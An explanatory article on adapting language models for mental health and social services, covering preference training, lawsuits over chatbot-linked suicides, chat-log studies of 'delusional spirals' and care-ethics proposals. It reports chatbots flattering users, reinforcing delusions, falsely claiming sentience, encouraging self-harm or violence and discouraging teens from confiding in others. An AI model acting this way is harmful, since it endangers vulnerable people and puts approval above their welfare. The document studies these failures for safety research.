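# Fine-tuning and aligning language models for mental health and social services

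## How language models are trained and what care work asks of them

Fine-tuning and aligning language models for mental health and social services means adapting general-purpose models to behave suitably in a care role, whether they talk with someone in distress or help a social worker with a case. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, and alignment is the wider effort to make a model behave as people want. Both are part of care-sensitive adaptation, which means changing a model's training data, feedback or evaluation so that its behaviour suits a care role and not just general assistance.

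### How many people use chatbots for support

About one US adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Use falls steeply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those 65 and over, according to the breakdown accompanying Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found a similar share among Americans aged 12 to 21. In November 2025, 19.2% of them said they had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% early that year. RAND also found that 63% of these users had told nobody.

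Other surveys report very different figures, and much of the difference is probably due to how they word the question. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7% of secondary and further-education students in England had used a chatbot this way in the past year. The survey ran from February to May 2025, close to the time of RAND's 13.1%, so growth in use can't explain the gap. It asked where students had gone for mental health support and listed chatbots beside websites and specialist services. A teenager who had complained to ChatGPT about an argument with a friend would plausibly count in the American figure but not in the English one.

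In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to pool the published surveys and estimated that roughly 27% of AI users, not of the whole population, use it for mental health support. Earlier claims ranged from 3% to 70%. The five surveys that verified who was answering averaged 19%, while the fourteen that did not, or did not specify, averaged 35.8%. The two groups differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to suspect that the pooled figure is too high.

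### From raw text to an assistant

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot at one in the morning that their sister hasn't replied since Sunday, that everyone has had enough of them, and that they are going to stop bothering people. A soothing reply might contain sympathy, praise for stepping back from people who make no effort, and a promise that the chatbot is always there to talk. A probing reply might contain the same sympathy, but also a reminder that a few days of silence can mean many things, a direct question about whether "stop bothering people" includes thoughts of suicide, and a suggestion to call one particular person tomorrow.

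Either would be a plausible continuation of the message. Training settles which of them the model is likelier to produce.

In pre-training, developers run vast amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets a little better at predicting each next word or piece of a word. By the end, the model can continue a message in the style of a textbook, a forum argument or a song lyric, but developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), a proposal for how regulators might judge health chatbots, points out that models inherit stigmatising attitudes towards schizophrenia and addiction from this text, along with culturally narrow ideas of distress and recovery. A developer can adapt a model at this stage by adding clinically informed text and filtering out the worst of the rest.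 But pre-training a large model from scratch costs far more than most care projects could afford, so they usually adapt a model that someone else has made.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate the replies in example conversations. If the examples resemble the soothing reply, the model learns to soothe. Many care projects fine-tune on counselling dialogues instead, because the method is simple and needs only good examples. Imitation teaches the model what a good reply sounds like, but it doesn't directly teach it which of two good-sounding replies is better.

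Preference training supplies that signal. Raters see both replies to the one-in-the-morning message and pick one, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices. There are two common ways to use them. One is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies raters would prefer and score new replies accordingly. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The other is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs themselves, making the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Both methods depend on the raters' choices. A crowd worker asked which reply is more helpful might well pick the soothing one, while a crisis counsellor asked which is safer for this person would almost certainly pick the probing one, so the same pair could train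 the model in opposite directions.

Many models also go through reinforcement learning that rewards sound step-by-step reasoning. This works best where someone can check the answer, but the message about the sister has no reference answer to check a reply against.

Human raters are slow and mostly leave their reasons unstated. Constitutional AI gives much of the choosing to another language model, which picks the reply that better fits a written set of principles (the constitution). How much this helps depends on how specific the principles are. Both replies would satisfy a rule requiring kindness and helpfulness, but only the probing one would satisfy a rule against reassurance that feeds avoidance. Williams and colleagues argue that existing constitutions are too general to settle such cases, and therefore argue for a clinical constitution with rules drawn from clinical practice. They also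 see a problem that better wording cannot fix. The judging model is a proxy for the intended values, the reward model imitates the judging model, and the judging model itself was produced by the same approval-driven training. It is unknown how much meaning is lost across these steps, and they concede that the field has few reliable ways to measure it.

The remaining adjustments don't change the model's weights. A deployer, meaning the company or charity that offers the model to users, can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, such as to ask about safety and never to diagnose. The deployer can also add filters that screen messages to and from the model and might display a helpline number when someone mentions suicide. These measures are quick and cheap, but they have limits. *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*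 (Eck, 2026), an article in Harvard Medical School's magazine, reports that chatbots routinely breach the ethical standards of mental health practice even when instructed to use evidence-based therapy techniques. And a filter that looks for words about suicide would miss a user who hints at it by saying they won't bother people any more.

Testing can also influence which version of a model is released. A developer that releases the version with the highest general helpfulness score may well choose a different one from a developer that asks crisis counsellors to grade the versions.

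### What care workers learn to do

Counsellors, crisis-line workers and social workers do quite different jobs, but their training overlaps. A counsellor may see the same person every week for a year, a crisis-line worker may speak to a caller only once, and a social worker may hold legal powers over a family as well as a duty to help it.

They learn to ask the questions needed to assess risk. A crisis-line worker who heard the message about the sister would ask outright about suicide and, if the answer was yes, about a plan and the means to carry it out. A social worker would also want to know who else is in the home and whether anyone there is in danger.

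Care workers learn to build a working alliance, which is a bond between worker and client together with agreement on their goals and how to reach them. Warmth helps create the alliance, but its purpose is not to make the client like the worker. The alliance is a large part of why a client can hear something unwelcome from a worker and still return the following week.

Much of the skill lies in validating a feeling without endorsing the belief attached to it. If someone says that their sister has gone silent and that everyone has had enough of them, a chatbot can acknowledge the hurt without agreeing that everyone has given up on them. In exposure therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, as Eck describes it, the clinician leads the patient into a situation they dread, such as touching a doorknob, and the patient has to hold back from the ritual that would calm them, such as washing their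 hands. A chatbot that confirmed for the tenth time that the doorknob was clean would please the patient but reinforce the disorder. The therapist is using clinically appropriate friction, which is challenge, delay or refusal of reassurance that is less pleasant at the time but helps the person in the long run.

Care work also requires boundaries. Counsellors end sessions, and they do not become friends with clients or promise to be there at any hour, a promise the soothing reply contains. Workers also learn the limits of their competence and how to refer someone on. A referral fails if the telephone number is wrong, and software has a poor record on this. Eck cites a 2024 review of mental health apps by the psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues, which found that only 15% of the apps directed users to 988, the US suicide hotline. Fourteen apps, with more than 3.5 million downloads between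 them, gave other crisis numbers that were incorrect or did not work.

Care workers also have a duty to keep what they hear confidential. They explain early on that confidentiality ends in cases of serious danger to someone's life or abuse of a child or vulnerable adult. They must then act under safeguarding, the duty to protect people from abuse and neglect. A chatbot has no professional registration and is not bound by these duties in the way a registered worker is. According to Eck, even the health version of ChatGPT falls outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law, because OpenAI presents it as a supplement to medical advice and not a replacement.

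Supervisors also review care workers' cases at regular intervals, however experienced the workers are. Williams and colleagues base their whole proposal on a comparison with this system, matching professional codes to a model's written values, clinical training to the model's training, and supervision to monitoring after release. The comparison helps identify what is missing, and by their account monitoring is the least developed of the three. It has limits, because a model, unlike a counsellor, cannot answer to a supervisor for a decision or lose the right to practise over it.

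### Where approval and welfare come apart

Preference training optimises a model's replies for approval, while care work aims to improve how someone is doing six months later. The rater is usually a stranger who reads a single exchange. Some developers also train on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up. These come from the person the reply is meant to help, but users give them in the moment, when a soothing reply feels best. Neither kind of feedback records what happens afterwards, such as whether a lonely user's sister phoned that week.

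The best-known product of this gap is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy can arise without anyone designing it. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to agree more. Eck, however, calls sycophancy a phenomenon "designed to increase user retention". Williams and colleagues put more weight on commerce, since companies profit when users keep talking and so have a reason to see friction as a defect. Hiring clinicians as raters would address the raters' bias but not the commercial incentive.

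User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of benefit. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery rather than the quality of the advice. The English students were less satisfied. Okechukwu and colleagues report that 55.9% found the support helpful and 63.2% wanted more than they had received. Psychologists, who follow people for longer, are more worried. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association (APA), 36% said that patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot. This figure reflects clinicians' impressions of people already in treatment, so it does not show how common dependency is among all users.

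Harms that build up over time are a harder problem. A single soothing reply is harmless and perhaps even kind. But if the chatbot sends one every night for three months while the person withdraws a little more each week, it could help leave them with no one else to talk to. Williams and colleagues list gradual harms of this kind, including a weakening sense of agency, habitual avoidance, and distorted beliefs that grow because the model keeps mirroring them. These harms can develop without any single message breaking a rule or losing a side-by-side comparison. To catch the pattern, a developer would have to judge the whole course of the conversations, across sessions, and few have tools for that.

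A single message can also contain too little information to judge. In Eck's article, Torous gives the example of a person who asks for help writing a goodbye letter to colleagues. The person might be retiring or planning suicide, and a counsellor who knew them could probably tell which. Torous's group has tried to supply some of the missing context with data from phones and wearable sensors. Given 153 mock cases with such data, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, recognised worsening depression every time but was right only 52% of the time across all the clinical patterns in the test.

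### Three kinds of deployment

Most of the people in these surveys were probably using general-purpose models, which are built for all kinds of tasks, and distress is one of thousands of topics they handle. Purpose-built models are adapted for psychological support or another care role. In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) set a minimum standard for the label: training data that address mental health, safeguards and pre-release tests specific to it, and reward signals that track health outcomes and clinical appropriateness, not only engagement or satisfaction. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the definition suits their product. It is still useful because it excludes apps that only add a system prompt telling a general-purpose model to act as a therapist, which a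 customer could easily mistake for a purpose-built model.

The label describes how a developer made a product, not how well the product works. Eck reports that Torous and his colleagues have found that small models fine-tuned for mental health are currently not meaningfully safer than larger general models and do not perform meaningfully better.

When a tool assists a human worker, the client never talks to the model. The tool might suggest a question about suicide to a helpline volunteer, who decides whether to ask it, or draft a case note for a social worker to correct. This relies on the worker reading the draft. Sabine Wilhelm, a psychologist at Harvard, and her colleagues tried ChatGPT in this role by asking it for graded plans of exposure exercises for invented patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Independent experts judged specialist clinicians' plans to be more thorough and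 better suited to the patients. Wilhelm still saw promise in ChatGPT's drafts, given that nobody had fine-tuned the model for the job.

People move between these kinds of tool, and not always by choice. Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026 because of regulatory uncertainty, and Stamatis and colleagues asked former users where they had gone for support. A general-purpose chatbot was now the main source for 27.1%, while 8.1% relied mainly on a private therapist, 4.9% relied mainly on the National Health Service, and 26% had sought no support. Only 5.3% of those invited replied, and they had used Ash more heavily than those who didn't reply, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the reasons people gave are still informative. Among the 157 who used general-purpose AI for support, 78.3% chose it for instant access, 73.9% chose it for its cost, and 18.5% said it felt more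 helpful than the alternatives.

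## What case reports and lawsuits show

The first well-documented failures of chatbots in care happened in 2023, in two support services. Later cases were much more serious, and most involved ChatGPT, which people had started using for support on their own initiative.

### Two support services in 2023

In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, promoted a chatbot called Tessa as "a meaningful prevention resource" while closing its long-running helpline (WYSU, 2023). NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing the change (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Social media posts had documented Tessa giving people weight-loss advice, including how large a calorie deficit to aim for (The Washington Times, 2023).

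Hardly anyone disputes these facts. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that such language went against the charity's policies and core beliefs. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and WYSU attributes the dieting advice to AI capabilities that came later. A calorie target is an ordinary answer to someone who asks a general assistant about losing weight, but it could be dangerous for someone with anorexia. Tessa seems to have lacked a clinical check after the change, with its intended users in mind. Whether the advice made anyone ill is unknown.

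Koko, a service whose users support one another, tried a more cautious approach: peer supporters could have GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, draft a reply, which they then edited, sent or rejected. The company's co-founder announced in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way. He told Gizmodo that the test had covered some 30,000 messages and that Koko ended it after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile". Yet he said in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than others. The ratings conflicted with his own sense of what support should be, though that was also an impression rather than a measurement.

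The dispute over Koko is mostly about consent. Critics accused the company of experimenting on people in distress without properly telling them. The co-founder replied that Koko had explained the bot when users signed up and had labelled every message the bot helped to write. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) includes a correction reflecting his clarifications. GPT-3 was a general-purpose model, so the main protection was the peer supporter, who could reject a bad draft. It is not known how carefully supporters read the drafts.

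### Deaths, delusions and the private suits

The deaths of two teenagers by suicide drew wide press coverage in 2024 and 2025. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and Adam Raine, aged 16, had been using ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide.

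Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases, including the Raine family's and one over a murder-suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. One of the private suits filed in October concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the group that brought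 it.

No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations are true. The coordination order is procedural and rests on a finding that the cases share questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. In August 2026 the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

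Unlike most claims of psychological harm, these cases can usually be checked against a transcript. If a family alleges that ChatGPT wrote a particular sentence, the account's records can probably confirm or refute it, but they can't show what the person would have done had the reply been different. Lawyers also choose which passages to quote. A log might contain one reply that endorsed a person's despair and twenty that urged them to call a crisis line, and each side could accurately quote the replies that support its case.

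In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. OpenAI had adapted ChatGPT for people in crisis, for example by training it to suggest crisis lines, but these protections did not hold up over weeks of conversation, which is how the people in these cases tended to use it. Most of the coordinated suits concern GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. OpenAI withdrew an especially sycophantic update of GPT-4o in April 2025, and in October 2025 it retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress.

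### The suits by US states

Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it sued the maker of Character.AI early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Florida alleges that both defendants marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). It also claims that ChatGPT is a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

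Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims for a harmful product, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its sycophancy and imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI intended to make users dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities, as Levy reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The states are seeking court-ordered changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states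 sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

The states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, so these should not be counted as eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI replied, in a statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Even if both figures are right, they don't rebut the complaint, because the alleged harms are mostly to heavy users, and a small group could talk to ChatGPT for hours every night while the average stayed that low.

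Even if the states win, the result might not reveal much about causes. A family suing over a death has to persuade a court that ChatGPT contributed to it. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, where the central question is whether OpenAI misled people, so they could win without any court deciding what led to a particular suicide. The parties could also settle, as Meta did in August 2026, when it agreed to pay $18 billion, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media.

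### How a chatbot and a user might share a delusion

Many of the plaintiffs describe a belief that grew over weeks of conversation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Mental Health* in 2026) proposes a mechanism for this. In a folie à deux, two people share a delusion and each strengthens it in the other. In the proposed mechanism, a chatbot takes the place of the second person.

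Suppose a man begins to suspect that his colleagues are watching him. He tells a chatbot that two of them stopped talking when he walked in, and asks whether that is odd. Preference training has made agreement likely, so the reply treats his suspicion as reasonable. He takes this as an outside opinion from a fluent, confident and well-informed source, and becomes surer. In his next message, he states the surveillance as a fact. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so it is now more likely to treat the surveillance as real, which can strengthen his belief further and repeat the cycle.

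A second loop happens at the same time. The man comes to feel that the chatbot understands him, so he talks to it more and to his colleagues less. That cuts him off from the people most likely to tell him that they had stopped talking for an ordinary reason. A friend might also get tired of the subject or argue with him, but if a chatbot's reply is too sceptical for him, he can give it new instructions or start a new conversation.

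The same replies would have little effect on most people. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loops to be strongest in people with psychosis, who tend to form firm beliefs on thin evidence, and in people who are isolated or socially anxious, who find a companion that never rejects them especially attractive. They also doubt that existing filters would catch such a gradual process.

The account is plausible, and the first loop follows fairly directly from how these models work, but the evidence is thin. Two of the researchers have seen similar dynamics among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in UK clinics. The team's only experiment was a simulation in which a language model played both the user and the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to infer causes from anecdotal reports. They also acknowledge that the second loop is weakened by the lack of much direct evidence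 that seeing a chatbot as human makes people easier to persuade. One study they cite found that shifts in belief on a general knowledge task depended more on how intelligent people thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was.

The delusion may also have worsened regardless of the chatbot's replies. Someone in the early stages of mania may sleep very little, send thousands of messages, and become more grandiose whatever the chatbot says. The transcript would look much the same as one in which the chatbot's agreement made the delusion worse. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing who introduced each new element of the belief and whether a more sceptical chatbot would have slowed its development.

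### What nineteen people's chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own account or their family's. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such users. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

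There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers drew up 28 labels, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a Google model apply them. They checked a sample of 560 judgments by hand. The model's agreement with the human majority, corrected for chance, was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 among the humans. That is decent for such subjective labels, but it still allows many errors. Two researchers reviewed every message the model had flagged as a violent thought and confirmed only 82 of 133. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. They used only the confirmed messages in both categories.

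More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained at least one mark of sycophancy. This figure may overstate the problem, because one of the most common marks was summarising what the user had just written, which counsellors do deliberately to show that they are listening. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

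Some of the logs show how a person went from ordinary use to a delusion. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Others worked out rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality from one session to the next, and feared that its developer would erase it. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him.

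The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. According to the project summary by Moore and colleagues, when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They did worse with violent thoughts, which they discouraged in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated in 33.3%. These percentages come from a few dozen messages by a handful of people, so they can't be used to estimate how ChatGPT responds in general, but they show that both kinds of reply occurred, sometimes to people in real danger. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

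The study also bears on the second of Dohnány and colleagues' loops. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it did after other messages, allowing for how far along it already was. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the conversation went on for over 50% longer. The researchers are clear that these are only correlations. The messages may have kept people talking, but a user who is already absorbed in the relationship is also more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

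A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The researchers recruited users who reported harm and dropped logs that showed no signs of delusion. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the study can't show whether the chatbots flattered these 19 people more than they flatter everyone else. If ordinary heavy users receive just as much praise and come to no harm, sycophancy alone is a poor explanation, and the person's own vulnerability must matter a great deal. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed people who had been through such episodes. The interviews add users' own accounts but still don't compare them with users who came to no harm.

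### How common the harms are, and what causes them

A single authentic transcript is enough to prove that a model can fail in a particular way. It also shows the order in which things went wrong and gives developers a specific behavior to test, such as whether a model still questions a delusion after three hundred messages. But very little is known about how often these failures happen.

Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 relevant articles among 3,137. These articles describe harms ranging from reinforced delusions and emotional dependence to weaker critical thinking, privacy breaches and the sudden shutdown of a service that people relied on. The evidence for these harms is very uneven. Dependence was covered in 36 articles, most of them correlational studies. Only seven covered delusions or psychosis linked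 to chatbots. Six of those were purely conceptual, and the seventh tested models on simulated users. Of the 29 empirical articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to set prompts and only one was a case report.

The reviewers conclude that nobody has established how often harmful replies occur in such use, or whether they make anyone's symptoms worse. A user might ignore a bad reply. The reviewers deliberately left out benefits, did not grade the quality of the studies, and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44) on which articles to include, but these limits hardly affect the finding that evidence on psychosis is scarce. Torous, one of the reviewers, says in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* that researchers haven't measured harms because they have no agreed list of them and no standard way to measure them.

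Counting the reported cases would not show how often chatbots contribute to harm. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in 2025. In a group that large, many people will develop psychosis or die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and some of them will have been talking to one shortly before. Journalists and lawyers pick out those cases, which can inflate the count. Other cases are missed because some families never look through the chat history and so never connect it with what happened.

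Clinical records avoid some of this selection because patients don't have to sue or talk to a reporter to appear in them. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues that searched a large sample of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But a psychiatrist who never asks about chatbot use may not record it, and a note that a chatbot may have contributed is only the clinician's or patient's impression.

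It is also unclear whether chatbot use causes distress or distress leads to chatbot use. Diel and colleagues describe a study that measured 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the start predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This fits the idea that people who are already struggling turn to chatbots to escape. However, the study looked at dependence in teenagers, so it provides little evidence about psychosis in adults. Even if distress comes first, that would not excuse a harmful reply, because replies matter most to people who are already in distress.

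Better answers would require conversations from users who came to no harm or narrowly avoided it, as well as those that ended in tragedy. Developers hold nearly all of these conversations. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities, including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm.

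## Proposals from care ethics and professional codes

Many of the harms in the lawsuits and chat logs built up over weeks of conversation that the user had come to treat as a relationship. Care ethics is about what people owe to those who depend on them, and several groups have tried to turn its ideas into requirements for language models. Others start from therapists' professional codes. These proposals are supported mostly by argument, along with two small experiments on written replies, neither of which tracked what happened to users.

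### What care ethics adds to rules and preferences

The psychologist Carol Gilligan began care ethics in the 1980s by studying how women reason about real moral dilemmas. Earlier research had found that men appealed to general principles. Collins recounts in *Care Ethics* that Gilligan's subjects talked about conflicting responsibilities to particular people, and that one of them saw the world as "a narrative of relationships that extends over time". According to *Contemporary Ethics of Care*, the main wrongs from this perspective include deserting, hurting and isolating people. Critics objected that Gilligan was reinforcing a stereotype of women as natural carers. Later care ethicists present the theory as guidance for everyone.

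The philosopher Nel Noddings and others think moral thinking should start from sympathy, the effort to see a situation as the other person sees it rather than to imagine yourself in their place. In a passage that Collins quotes, Noddings distrusts highly mathematical moral schemes because people get caught up in their workings and lose sight of "the plight of real people". This could easily happen to a developer tuning a chatbot to win slightly more side-by-side comparisons.

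In *Creating Caring Institutions*, the political scientist Joan Tronto (2010) gives the theory a structure that developers can use more directly. She divides care into four phases, each with a matching quality: noticing a need (attentiveness), taking responsibility for it (responsibility), doing the work (competence), and evaluating how well the care met the need (responsiveness). For the message sent at one in the morning about the silent sister, attentiveness means noticing the phrase about not bothering people any more. Responsibility means that somebody is accountable for what happens next, and competence means asking about suicide in a way the person can answer. Responsiveness means finding out whether the reply helped, which preference training usually leaves out.

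Tronto's objection to customer satisfaction scores was about institutions such as hospitals and schools, but it applies closely to chatbots. Relying on these scores assumes a rational, well-informed consumer, and people who need care often can't be that. Competition doesn't solve the problem, because it shows only that one provider is better than another, and all of them may be bad. Pairwise comparison has the same weakness, since a rater who must choose between two soothing replies has to pick one even if both are bad.

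Rules are still necessary. Collins points out that someone can feel equal sympathy for two people, and that a principle should sometimes overrule sympathy, as when parents practise tough love. Clinically appropriate friction is similar, because a carer who acted on sympathy alone would probably give the reassurance. Edwards (2009), writing about nursing, was more sceptical and concluded that the most distinctive forms of care ethics are the least plausible, and that the more plausible forms are no better than the "four principles" of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). Edwards may be right about the philosophy, but Tronto's phases would still be a useful checklist for a developer, because a company could endorse all four principles and never check what happened after the reply.

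### Recording why a rater chose a reply

Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, apply related feminist ideas to preference training. They argue that values are situated, so what they mean, how people act on them, and how they rank against one another all depend on the person and the moment. In their example, a crowd worker under acute stress asks a model for advice about stress and chooses a reply offering sympathy and encouragement over one offering practical coping strategies. The training data record only the choice, so the model learns to prefer sympathy to practical advice in general, including for people who needed the advice.

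*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the same complaint, and adds that a pairwise choice doesn't show how strong the preference was or whether the rater was thinking of themselves or the public good. Developers then average these choices into a single reward model, which hides disagreement among raters. In the studies that Arzberger and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another only 63% to 77% of the time.

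They propose three changes. Situated annotation would have raters record their reasons and circumstances along with their choices, and would collect the same information from users after release. Expressive instruction would replace the single reward function with several, so that training preserves conflicting values, and would let outsiders inspect what each function had learned. Reflexive adaptation would then adjust the model's behaviour to the situation in which someone uses it, either by personalising replies or by looking for conduct that people with different values could all accept.

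Situated annotation seems the most useful of these for care work, because a clinician can hardly judge a reply without knowing who it is for. Personalisation is riskier. Arzberger and colleagues warn that it can create echo chambers. If a man suspects his colleagues of watching him, a chatbot that adapted to his outlook would make the delusional loop worse.

Asking for reasons also assumes that raters have them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people readily answer questions on which they have no real opinion. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference training that uses a reward model.) When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority judgement of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater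 with no settled view could invent a reason as easily as a rating. Clinicians who know the case should do better, though they also disagree about replies.

### What developers would owe their users

*Regulating AI in Mental Health* (Tavory, 2024) begins with a WhatsApp message from a mental health support bot to a user called Rachel. The message said that it had been a privilege to support her and that from 18 May support would be available only through a paid version. Professional obligations limit how a therapist can end treatment, but the company behind the bot had no such obligations, even though its product had behaved much like a therapist.

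Tavory, a legal scholar, argues that the usual principles of responsible AI would not have helped Rachel. A company could be transparent, fair, secure and careful with data, and still drop her. Tavory proposes a duty of care that covers the relationship as well as the product. Its details come from Tronto's four qualities and a fifth that Tronto added later, "caring with", which means sharing decisions with the people affected. Developers would have to work out which needs their product can't meet, stay responsible for as long as people use it, watch for adverse events, provide a route to a human, and involve patients in the design. They would also have to plan how the service ends. Services can end for regulatory as well as commercial reasons, as Slingshot AI's withdrawal of Ash from the UK shows.

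Tavory would give the detailed judgments to committees modelled on hospital ethics committees, which would consult patients among others. Such reviews would be voluntary and would proceed case by case, which Tavory acknowledges is a weakness. A company short of cash could ignore the advice. Narrow duties, such as a notice period before closure or a ban on selling users' conversations, would probably be the easiest to write into law.

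Caroline Green, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, apply Tronto's ideas to whole communities. The institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* lists the principles of attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. Solidarity concerns how groups with different norms can cooperate. Symbiosis means that an AI system should belong to the community it serves and that its growth should be limited, which Green and Tang call "enoughness". For a crisis line, this might mean that callers and volunteers help decide how its model behaves, and that nobody tries to turn the model into an everyday companion. Green and Tang offer the principles as a complement to existing alignment methods. They are far from being a training procedure, and a developer would struggle to show whether it had met them.

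*Beyond Assistance* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2025) proposes the SAFE-i guidelines (Supportive, Adaptive, Fair and Ethical Implementation) for data, engineering and deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should train on real conversations, with consent, and have experts label urgency and risk. They should also prefer open models, which outsiders can inspect, have the model pass uncertain high-risk cases to a person, and run a pilot before a full release.

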